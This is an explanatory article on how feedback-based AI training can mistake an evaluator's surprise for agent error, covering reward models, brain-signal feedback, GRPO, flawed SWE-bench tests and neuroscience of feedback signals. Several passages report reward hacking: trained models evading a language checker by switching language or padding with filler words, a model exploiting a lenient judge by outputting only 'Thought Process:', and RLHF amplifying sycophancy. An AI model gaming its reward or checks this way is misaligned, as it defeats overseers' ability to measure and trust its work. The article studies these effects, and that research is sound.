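# When Evaluator Surprise Is Mistaken for Agent Error in Feedback-Based Training

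## Surprise, error and the feedback that trains an agent

Feedback-based training is a family of machine-learning methods that train an AI system on reactions to what it does. The reaction can be a score, a choice between two answers, a button press or a brain signal. The person or program that reacts is the evaluator. Developers use these methods when they cannot easily write a formula for good behavior or demonstrate it themselves. The methods work only to the extent that negative reactions indicate that the system acted badly.

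An evaluator can also react badly to an action that was right but unexpected. An error is an action that is worse for the stated goal than an available alternative, whether or not anyone expected it. Surprise is how improbable the evaluator thought the action was, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability. In base 2, an action the evaluator gave a one-in-two chance has a surprise of 1 bit, and an action given a one-in-sixteen chance has a surprise of 4 bits. Surprise doesn't depend on whether the action was good. A false rejection occurs when an evaluator marks a correct action as wrong.

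SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source software projects, contains an example. An AI model receives a description of a problem and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests that it cannot see. One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The description asks that pyreverse use type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. The developers who first solved the problem wrote a new function, get_annotation, and their tests import it by name. The function is not in the description, and a good solution does not need it. A model that solves the problem another way gets an import error before the tests check any diagrams. Many valid solutions fail like this, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

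OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In 49 of them (35.5 percent), the tests enforced implementation details and so failed many working solutions. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, but 49 tasks are already a tenth of the 500. A newer benchmark has the same problem. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30 percent of tasks are broken, with overly strict tests among the four main causes.

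A test file assigns no probabilities, so the expectation in these cases came from the developers, who wrote tests for the repair they had just made. SWE-bench Verified measures models and does not train them, but rewarding a model in training for passing such tests would penalize sound repairs and reward lucky guesses about names. Prior exposure also helps a model pass. On a task from Django, a web framework, the tests need a parameter that the description does not explicitly require, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes while working on the solution.

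### How a reaction becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the system that learns and acts. In each situation, or state, it chooses an action according to its policy, which gives the probability of every available action. The agent then receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as their running example in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. In this example, the state is the image on the screen, an action moves the player's figure, and the reward comes from the game score.

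Many training methods also use the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average behavior in the same state. The formula is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a. If the agent can expect 10 points from some position and a jump raises that to 12, the jump has an advantage of 2. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

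When a person watches the agent and presses a button for "good" or "bad", the designer must decide what the press means. Some designers treat it as the reward itself. In one system that Zhang and colleagues describe, a press gives the agent +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counts as 0. The TAMER method treats the press as a judgment of the action's long-run value. It fits a function that predicts the trainer's feedback for each state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. COACH treats the press as the advantage, on the reasoning that a trainer may praise an improvement warmly at first and stop once the agent makes it every time. Feedback can therefore change with the evaluator's expectations without being faulty. It becomes a problem when the evaluator penalizes a better action because it was unexpected.

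Some methods, such as Advise, allow for mistaken evaluators. Advise has a parameter C for the probability that any given label is correct. If D is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, Advise puts the probability that the action is good at C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D). With C = 0.8, a single "wrong" label gives 20 percent, and three give about 1.5 percent. That steep fall makes sense if the evaluator's mistakes are independent. But an evaluator who rejects an action because it is unfamiliar will probably reject it again for the same reason, in which case three labels carry little more information than one.

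Ratings and comparisons ask for more deliberate judgments. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a rating is a number from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behavior, and a comparison is a preference between two stretches, or a tie. Researchers often favor comparisons because they assume that people find them easier than absolute scores. A common next step is to train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to predict which outputs people will prefer, and to let its predictions serve as the agent's reward. In the version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. If R1 and R2 are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

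exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

Suppose two clips are equally good but one shows a familiar technique, and people choose the familiar one 73 percent of the time. The reward model that best fits these choices gives the familiar clip a reward 1 unit higher, since the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1. The formula has no separate term for familiarity, so the preference becomes part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues note that human feedback can cover as little as 1 percent of the agent's actions. The reward model scores the rest, so the preference spreads to actions that people never rated.

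An error-related potential (ErrP) is a change in the scalp's electrical activity after a person notices an apparent error, their own or a machine's. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) used ErrPs so that people could give feedback by watching an agent play a game, without pressing anything. A program classifies the brain recording after an action, and a detected ErrP counts against that action. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier systems often treated the signal as a plain yes or no. It lists as an advantage that ErrPs arise automatically and involuntarily. This is also a drawback when surprise can be mistaken for error, because a person can reconsider an odd-looking move before pressing a button but cannot withhold an ErrP.

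### Four cases, and why two are not enough

An action can be expected or unexpected, and right or wrong, which makes four cases. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2020) describes an experiment that includes all four. Participants watched a player follow a ball under one of two moving shells and then point a joystick at a shell. The player was fictitious, though the experimenters introduced him with a name and a photograph. Participants could always see where the ball was. In half of the trials the ball switched shells on the way, and the experimenters had told participants that the player would almost never notice.

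| | Right for the goal | Wrong for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by the evaluator | Player sees fair play and points to the ball | Player misses the switch and points to the empty shell |
| Unexpected by the evaluator | Player misses the switch but points to the ball anyway | Player sees fair play and points to the empty shell |

Evaluators risk rejecting correct actions that they did not expect. The famous example of such an action is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016.

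Many studies and training sets contain only expected right actions and unexpected wrong ones. Suppose that an evaluator's reaction, whether a voltage or a rating, follows the rule

reaction = a + b × error + c × surprise,

where error and surprise are each 0 or 1 for simplicity. Expected right actions produce a reaction of a. Unexpected wrong actions produce a + b + c. The difference between them is b + c, and the data cannot show how much of it belongs to b. A pure error detector (c = 0) and a pure surprise detector (b = 0) fit equally well, and more trials of the same two kinds only measure the sum more precisely. Unexpected right actions break the tie because they produce a + c. Expected wrong actions produce a + b, and with all four cases a researcher can also check whether the two effects simply add.

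The confusion is widespread in research on brain signals. Albrecht and Bellebaum observe that accuracy and expectancy usually go together in easy tasks, where errors are rare. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2022), in *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, likewise note that a theory in which the brain responds to bad outcomes can fit most experiments just because the bad outcomes were also unexpected. Robotics researchers have adopted the same design. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 articles, and in seven of them the researchers had programmed the robot to make errors at random in 20 to 35 percent of trials. Some of these errors were only unexpected stops. For a person who has learned the frequencies, an error at the 20 percent rate has a surprise of 2.3 bits, while a correct move has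 only 0.3.

Making errors as common as correct actions doesn't ensure that evaluators expect both equally, because people form expectations from more than frequencies. In the brain-imaging experiment of *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, the observed partner erred half the time, yet a cue before each action still led observers to expect a particular response. It is safer to measure what the evaluator expects. Albrecht and Bellebaum also used a player who was wrong in half of the completed trials, but they interrupted 48 other trials before he chose and asked participants where he would point.

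### Prediction, approval and novelty

The word "expect" can mean predicting what an agent will do or believing what it ought to do. A participant who has just watched the ball switch shells predicts that the player will point to the empty shell, but also knows that the right answer is the shell with the ball. The first is a predictive expectation and the second is a normative one. If the player happens to point to the ball, he violates the prediction but satisfies the norm. Surprise as defined above concerns only the prediction. A rating is supposed to be based on the norm, but a stream of button presses or brain recordings doesn't show which of the two a person reacted to.

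Normative expectations can also be mistaken. The pyreverse tests wrongly required, in effect, that any repair contain a function called get_annotation. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) formalizes the problem for robots. A person's expectations rest on beliefs about the task, which may differ drastically from the robot's real capabilities and constraints. The paper calls a reward function misspecified if some policy that is optimal for the robot under that function fails to meet one of the person's expectations. It proves that in some cases every reward function that suits the person's picture of the task is misspecified for the robot's actual situation. This definition puts the fault in the reward function, but when the person is wrong about what the robot can do, the expectation may need to change instead. An evaluator who penalizes the robot for departing from that mistaken expectation adds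 an error to the training data.

Novelty is also different from surprise. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a kitchen whose fridge is away for repair. Someone who knew about the repair finds the new arrangement novel but not surprising, while someone who didn't know is surprised. The paper defines novelty by how rarely a person has met a situation, with one never seen before as the extreme case, and surprise by how improbable the situation was given what came just before.

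To separate novelty from surprise, the experimenters had 12 people search a maze of ten images plus a goal image. At each image, participants clicked one of four disks to move to another. They had seen every image in advance but did not know how the images connected. The first search took 118 clicks on average, and by the second everyone needed fewer than 20. After five searches, the experimenters swapped two of the images without telling anyone. Both images were familiar by then, so they had little novelty, but they were highly surprising because they appeared in the wrong places. The next search took 68 clicks on average.

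Novelty is the negative logarithm of an image's share of all the images seen so far, with one extra sighting added for each of the 11 images. An image seen 5 times in 5 steps has a share of 6/16 and a novelty of about 1. If it is seen 5 times in 500 steps, its share is 6/511 and its novelty is about 4.4. Xu and colleagues defined surprise as a constant divided by the probability of the next image, given the current image and the click. The logarithm of that quantity is the surprise defined earlier plus a constant, so the two measures rank events in the same order. A model that used both novelty and surprise predicted people's clicks better than 12 alternatives. In that model, novelty attracts people to places they have rarely seen, while surprise makes them learn faster, with a learning rate more than eight times higher after a highly surprising event than after an expected one. The study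 had only 12 participants, who were learning from their own moves and not judging anyone else's. Still, the result is evidence against treating "the evaluator has never seen this" and "the evaluator did not expect this" as one variable.

### Averages and single trials in brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single event is small compared with the signals from other brain activity, eye blinks and muscles, so researchers repeat the event many times and average the recordings. Albrecht and Bellebaum took the recording from 200 milliseconds before each of the player's choices to 600 milliseconds after it. They subtracted the average voltage of the first 200 milliseconds, discarded segments with extreme values, and averaged the rest for each participant and condition. Averaging tends to cancel out activity that has no fixed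 timing relative to the choice, leaving a curve of voltage against time called the event-related potential. If the background activity varies independently from trial to trial, averaging N trials divides it by the square root of N. Their design had about 52 trials per condition, which would reduce the background to roughly a seventh.

Averaging and pooling data can reveal fine distinctions. In the image maze, Xu and colleagues combined 2,524 trials from ten participants and found that surprise was associated with higher voltages about 300 milliseconds after an image appeared. Novelty was associated with higher voltages from about 200 to 320 milliseconds and lower voltages from about 450 to 550 milliseconds. But a clean curve does not isolate one mental process. Vidal and colleagues warn that a single deflection at the scalp may be the sum of several brain activities that overlap in time and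 space.

An agent that learns from ErrPs cannot wait for 52 repetitions. It needs feedback on the action it has just taken, so the classifier has to work from one noisy segment. In the articles that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, average detection accuracy ranged from 54 percent, in a test with only two participants, to 87.2 percent. If a robot errs in 20 to 35 percent of trials, a classifier that never reports an error is right 65 to 80 percent of the time. Unless researchers weight error and correct trials equally, much of the reported range is no better than what that classifier would achieve without using the brain signal.

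## Calculating the harm when surprise is scored as error

How much a surprised reaction reveals about an action depends on how often the agent errs, how often its errors surprise the evaluator, and how often its correct actions do. Suppose that 40 percent of an agent's actions are errors, that 80 percent of the errors surprise the evaluator, and that 10 percent of the correct actions do too. These rates are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. In 1,000 actions there are 400 errors, 320 of them surprising, and 600 correct actions, 60 of them surprising. So 320 of the 380 surprising actions are errors, or 84 percent. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

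P(error | surprise) = P(surprise | error) × P(error) / P(surprise).

Now suppose the agent improves until only 5 percent of its actions are errors. It has also picked up methods the evaluator doesn't know, so 20 percent of its correct actions are surprising. Errors still surprise the evaluator 80 percent of the time. In 1,000 actions, there are now 40 surprising errors and 190 surprising correct actions. If the evaluator marks all 230 as wrong, about 83 percent of those marks are false rejections.

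Most of this drop comes from the agent's improvement. If the agent erred in 5 percent of its actions and the evaluator were still surprised by 10 percent of the correct ones, the figure would fall to 30 percent. An evaluator can become a much worse error detector without reacting any differently, because the agent makes fewer errors.

At this stage, surprise is a bad reason to penalize an action but still a good reason to recheck it. A surprising action is more than three times as likely to be wrong as the average action, while an unsurprising one is wrong only 1.3 percent of the time. Someone who rechecked only the surprising actions would review 23 percent of the agent's work and find 80 percent of its errors.

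The assumption that errors stay just as surprising is probably too generous. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check answers written by weaker and stronger models. The checkers caught far fewer of the stronger models' wrong answers, because those answers followed consistently and clearly from an early mistake, while weak models tended to contradict themselves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a checker that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from strong ones. These checkers judged correctness, not surprise, but a plausible mistake should surprise people less too. If only 17 percent of errors surprised the evaluator in the second example, a surprising action would be wrong 4.3 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for all actions, so surprise would be very weak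 evidence that the action was right.

### If the mistakes were random

Feedback that is wrong five times in six when it reports an error sounds useless for training. If its mistakes were random, though, it would still work. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. Its advantage is that reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In their mathematical model, the direction of learning depends only on

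J = P(accepted | correct) − P(accepted | wrong).

If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, accuracy does not improve on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. Rad and colleagues also trained a model to write Python programs while randomly flipping some of the rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

The agent's error rate does not appear in J. For an evaluator who rejects whatever is surprising, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in the first example and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second. The individual verdicts became far less reliable, but the training signal barely weakened. (With the plausible mistakes, J would be −0.03.)

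This reassurance depends on every correct action having the same chance of rejection. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward error random if, once we know whether the answer is correct, the error is independent of the question and the answer, and systematic if it depends on some property of them, such as a format or a keyword. Errors caused by surprise are systematic because the evaluator keeps rejecting the same unfamiliar actions. With a positive J, mistakes may then become rarer while the best correct actions disappear.

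### How a surprise penalty changes the policy

Let q(a) be the quality of action a and p(a) the probability that the evaluator gave it. An evaluator whose reaction mixes quality with surprise supplies the reward

R(a) = q(a) + α log p(a).

Since surprise is −log p(a), this reward is the action's quality minus α times its surprise. The logarithm is natural, so halving an action's probability lowers its reward by 0.69α.

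Developers usually start from a reference policy π0, such as a language model before this stage of training, and penalize the new policy π for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(a)/π0(a)) over the actions that the new policy takes. With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

Σ π(a) R(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a)).

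Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the second term, the best policy puts all of its probability on whatever has the highest reward, even when something else is almost as good.

The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

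R(a) − β (log(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) shows that the best policy is proportional to π0(a) · exp(R(a)/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation for any reward. Substituting the surprise-penalized reward gives

π*(a) ∝ π0(a) · p(a)^(α/β) · exp(q(a)/β).

Korbak and colleagues interpret the general result as Bayesian updating, with π0 as the prior belief and exp(R(a)/β) as the evidence. On that interpretation, the factor p(a)^(α/β) counts the evaluator's expectations as evidence about which actions are good.

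If the reward is a pure surprise penalty, with no term for quality, and π0 is uniform, the best policy is proportional to p(a)^(α/β). When α = β, the agent takes each action as often as the evaluator expected. When α = 2β, it exaggerates the evaluator's expectations, so if the evaluator expected three actions with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the agent takes them 60, 38 and 2 percent of the time. The agent has learned to imitate the evaluator's expectations, so it does the task well only if those expectations favor good actions.

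In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked out the special case in which the evaluator's expectations match the reference policy, and estimated a positive α from human ratings of text. With p = π0, the two factors merge into π0(a)^(1 + α/β). If α = β, two equally good answers that the original model gave 60 and 40 percent of the time would move to 69 and 31 percent. This case matters because developers often start from a model trained on human writing. Such a model already favors what people expect, so the surprise penalty counts the same expectations a second time.

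### A familiar action against a better one

Suppose the agent must choose between a familiar action with quality 0.6 and a new one with quality 0.8. The evaluator gave the familiar action a probability of 0.5 and the new one 0.01, with the rest going to unavailable actions. The new action is better by 0.2, but the evaluator considered the familiar one 50 times as likely, and ln 50 ≈ 3.91. The new action therefore scores lower when α exceeds 0.2/3.91, or about 0.051. The table uses a uniform π0 and β = 0.1. All numbers are illustrative.

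| Weight on surprise (α) | Reward, familiar action | Reward, new action | Probability of choosing the new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.025 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 0.051 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0.003 |

At α = 0.1, the average quality of the agent's choices drops from 0.78 to 0.63. Changing β can't restore the right order, because the α threshold of 0.051 doesn't depend on β. A smaller β makes the agent choose the familiar action more consistently, and a larger β makes its choices more random. If the agent started with the evaluator's 50-to-1 preference for the familiar action, it would end up choosing the new action 13 percent of the time without a surprise penalty and 0.3 percent of the time with α = 0.1.

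The logarithm makes the penalty especially large for very unexpected actions. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. At α = 0.1, an action that improbable would need a quality advantage of 0.85 over one with a probability of 0.5. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, few actions could have such an advantage.

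A surprise penalty also favors familiar mistakes. An action with a quality of only 0.4 and a probability of 0.5 would score 0.33, about the same as the new action, which is twice as good. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar leniency in AI judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they had reached the same one.

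In one set of experiments, systematic false rejections seemed to do little lasting harm. Egashira and colleagues trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a checker that rejected any correct answer containing a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and eventually reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. Even a checker that rejected every answer written in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English.

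But the models could avoid rejection without giving worse answers, because a sum is equally correct with or without a formatting mark. In the two-action example, the agent can avoid the penalty only by choosing a worse action. The experiments still fit the formula well, since the models learned to produce what the checker would accept. But they measured accuracy at arithmetic, so they could not show a loss of quality among correct answers. Egashira and colleagues also note that if a checker rejected every answer in some subject, training on that subject could at best plateau, because no accepted alternative would exist.

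### Why more raters do not help

Developers often deal with unreliable ratings by collecting more of them. Suppose that rater i gives an action the score

q(a) + α log p(a) + noise,

where the noise is independent for each rater and averages zero. As with brain recordings, averaging n of them divides the noise by √n. The term α log p(a) is unchanged if all the raters have the same expectations, because averaging identical numbers returns the same number.

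In the two-action example with α = 0.1, suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new action gets the higher score 39 percent of the time with one rater per action, but only 0.3 percent of the time with 100. If the raters were noisy but not surprised, the same increase in raters would raise the figure from 61 to 99.8 percent. More ratings therefore make the wrong ranking more certain, and close agreement among the raters may only show that they all expected the same thing.

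In practice, raters share some of their mistakes and not others. A standard formula for how many independent votes k raters are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. On 1,000 items, all nine were wrong 51 times, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

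Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, so people seem to share fewer errors than AI models do. But the human majority defined the right answer, so a misconception held by most annotators would count as correct. The estimate is therefore not evidence that people lack shared blind spots.

Disagreement among raters reveals only the errors they do not share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point formally about panels of AI judges. Comparing the judges with each other cancels the shared part of their errors, so a panel cannot by itself detect a mistake that all its members endorse. Unlimited data would not help either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the reward a model would learn from a whole population of raters, with no sampling noise. If the raters favor answers that agree with the user,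 the learned reward has the same bias, and training can amplify it. The preference for familiar clips in the earlier example enters the reward in the same way.

### Whether the surprise fades in time

An evaluator who keeps seeing an action may come to expect it, and then p(a) rises and the penalty shrinks. Go players seem to have gone through something like this. *Hybrid social learning* describes research that compared players' moves from 300 years of human games with those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became publicly available. People probably copied the machine, though the timing alone does not prove it. The programs had learned mostly by playing against themselves, so they kept making surprising moves whatever people thought of them. An agent trained on people's reactions could learn to avoid such moves before people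 come to expect them.

In the two-action example, suppose that after each round of training, the evaluators watch the agent until their expectations match how often it takes each action. With α = β = 0.1, the new action has a probability of 0.13 after the first round, 0.52 after the second and 0.89 after the third, so the penalty delays the better action but doesn't prevent it. With α = 0.2, the probability is 0.003 after the first round and below 0.0001 after the second. The evaluators have learned that the agent almost never takes the new action, so it surprises them even more. In this model, the new action recovers only if α is below about 0.151.

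The calculation also assumes that the evaluators see the new action often enough to learn its true frequency. If the action has a probability of 0.003, a batch of 100 attempts has only about a one-in-four chance of containing it. If the developers have trained a reward model on old judgments and do not update it, the expectations reflected in its scores do not change during training, however often the action appears.

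The training method can eliminate a rare action even when the evaluator is fair. Under GRPO, every correct answer in a group gets the same advantage. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out that a type of solution that appears six times therefore gets six times as much total credit as one that appears once. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, the correct answer that was most probable at the start eventually displaces all the others, and an answer with zero probability can never be learned. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is what happens when an agent always gives the familiar, accepted answer. *PRISM* (2026) describes the result as a stall in which feedback keeps arriving, but only on variants of the same solution.

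He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, showed how strong this effect is when surprise plays no part in the judgment. They trained a model to write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof regardless of style. The model made 32 attempts at each theorem. Training made the more probable correct proofs even more probable but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. With a few attempts per theorem, the trained model solved more theorems than the original, but with hundreds it solved fewer.

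To counter training's bias toward proofs the model already finds probable, He and colleagues reduced the reward for such proofs when they were correct, by up to a quarter, and left the reward for wrong proofs at zero. Together with stronger regularization, this raised the number of training theorems solved from 7,860 to 8,023 out of 9,600. The adjustment is roughly the opposite of a surprise penalty, although it uses the agent's probabilities rather than an evaluator's. A surprise penalty would add to the bias.

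### When penalizing surprise helps

A surprise penalty improves training if unfamiliar actions really are worse on average and the rest of the reward doesn't already reflect this. If a correct action scores 1, an error scores 0, and we know only whether an action was surprising, the Bayes examples show how large the penalty should be. When 40 percent of actions are errors, the expected score is 0.16 for a surprising action and 0.87 for an unsurprising one, which justifies a penalty of 0.71. When 5 percent are errors, the expected scores are 0.83 and 0.99, which justifies a penalty of only 0.16. A penalty set early in training will therefore be too harsh later unless the developers reduce it. If reliable tests have already measured the quality of an action, the justified penalty is zero at any stage.

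The case for a penalty is strongest when an agent might exploit a flaw in its reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that accepted answers consisting of little more than an opening phrase. The model in training learned to exploit this, and 94 percent of its outputs became "Thought Process:". A surprise penalty would have counted against that output, because a person expecting a solution would have found it very improbable. Being too strict may also do less damage than being too lenient. In the programming experiments of Rad and colleagues, a model trained with accurate rewards scored 20.8. With J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most of the reward errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

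Some developers already train on something close to a pure surprise penalty. In majority-vote training, a model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches its most common one. A rare answer gets nothing, even if it is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised one model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. In the same study, only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the majority answer and so correctly earned nothing. Unusual answers were worse on average, so penalizing them helped.

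The benefit did not last in longer training on larger sets of problems. In one run, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another analysis, which pooled three models, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and gained it for only 0.7 percent, although their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

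## Testing whether brain responses to outcomes mark error or surprise

The harm from a surprise penalty depends on how much of the evaluator's reaction is surprise. Brain researchers have studied a version of this question for more than two decades. About 200 to 350 milliseconds after a person learns the outcome of a choice, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dips, usually more for bad outcomes than for good ones. This dip is called the feedback-related negativity (FRN). Researchers disagree about whether its size reflects how disappointing the outcome was or how unexpected it was.

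A prediction error is the gap between an outcome and what the person expected. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and someone has a 25 percent chance of winning. The expected value is 0.25, so a win produces a signed prediction error of +0.75 and a loss produces one of −0.25. The unsigned prediction error is the size of the gap, which is 0.75 for the win and 0.25 for the loss.

### Two theories of the same signal

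Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002 that the FRN carries a signed prediction error. Hajcak, Holroyd and colleagues describe the proposed steps in *Brain potentials associated with expected and unexpected good and bad outcomes*. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, predict whether events will turn out well. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain briefly become more active when that prediction becomes more favorable and less active when it becomes less favorable. This change reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps control actions. A drop in dopamine activity produces a large FRN there, and a rise produces a small one. The theory applies to any outcome a person regards as bad, such as lost money or a wrong answer.

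Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, offered a rival account, the predicted response-outcome (PRO) model. In this model, the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, learns how likely each possible outcome of an action is. It responds most strongly when a predicted outcome fails to happen, whether that outcome was good or bad. If V_i is the predicted probability of outcome i, and r_i is 1 when that outcome occurs and 0 when it does not, the response is

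Σ max(V_i − r_i, 0), summed over all outcomes i.

In the gamble with a 25 percent chance of winning, a win adds nothing to the sum for the fulfilled prediction of a win and 0.75 for the failed prediction of a loss. When the predictions are accurate and exactly one outcome occurs, the response is 1 minus the probability of that outcome, so it ranks events in the same order as surprise. Alexander and Brown call this response "negative surprise", where "negative" means that a predicted outcome did not happen, which may be good or bad.

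| Outcome | Its probability | Signed prediction error | Response in the PRO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected win | 75% | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unexpected win | 25% | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expected loss | 75% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unexpected loss | 25% | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Both theories predict a large response to an unexpected loss. For an unexpected win, Holroyd and Coles predict the smallest FRN of the four outcomes, while the PRO model predicts a response as strong as the one to an unexpected loss.

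Recordings from monkeys give the PRO model some support. The activity of certain neurons climbs until a reward is due and peaks if the reward does not arrive. Alexander and Brown also used the model to simulate the FRN and a range of brain-imaging findings. They had fitted it only to people's behavior, so these simulations can test whether the model predicts the direction of an effect, but not its size.

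### Experiments with unexpected good outcomes

In one experiment, 20 people chose between a sure 3 cents and a gamble while a functional MRI scanner tracked their blood oxygen as an indicator of brain activity. In some blocks of trials, the gamble had an 80 percent chance of paying about 4 cents. In others, it had a 5 percent chance of paying about 64 cents. Its average value was 3.2 cents either way. People often took the 5 percent gamble, and when they did, they were trying to win but expected to lose.

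The anterior cingulate responded more to losses when wins were common and more to wins when losses were common. A region that detected failure to get what a person wanted would have responded more to losses in both cases, so the reversal favors the PRO model. However, the comparison used only the 14 people who had won in both kinds of block, and their median number of long-shot wins was two. A long-shot win was also 16 times as large as an ordinary one, so its size, as well as its rarity, may have contributed to the response.

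Scalp recordings have been less consistent. One experiment found a larger negativity after unexpected "correct" messages than after unexpected "error" messages, and a similar experiment found the opposite. Critics of the first experiment argued that its scoring method had mixed the FRN with the P300, a positive wave that follows it.

A time-estimation task removes the difference in the size of wins. Participants pressed a button when they thought a set time had passed, which was 2.5 seconds in the MRI version. The program kept adjusting its standards so that each person received positive feedback about 20 percent of the time, negative feedback about 20 percent and intermediate feedback about 60 percent, which made positive and negative feedback equally rare. In scalp recordings, both produced an FRN. In the scanner, with 17 participants, both activated the anterior cingulate more than intermediate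 feedback did, with no detected difference between them (p = 0.78). *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016) cites the scanner result as support for the PRO model, but with 17 participants, a small difference between positive and negative feedback could have gone undetected. Another region, the ventral striatum, did respond more to positive feedback than to negative feedback.

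In *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*, Talmi, Atkinson and El Deredy compared money with painful electric shocks. The voltage was more negative when a reward was unexpectedly missing than when one unexpectedly came, as Holroyd and Coles would predict. The same was true of shocks, but a signed reward error should have made the voltage more negative when a shock came, because escaping a shock is the better outcome.

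This result suggests that the FRN responds to whether something important happened or failed to happen. Talmi and colleagues call this a salience prediction error, although many researchers use "salience" for the unsigned error. The result does not show that the FRN measures surprise alone, because an unexpected shock and an unexpected escape are both surprising. The PRO model can produce the same pattern if the brain predicts only the shock, since an escape then leaves a failed prediction and a shock does not. If the brain also predicts "no shock" as a separate outcome, the model produces equal responses to shocks and escapes.

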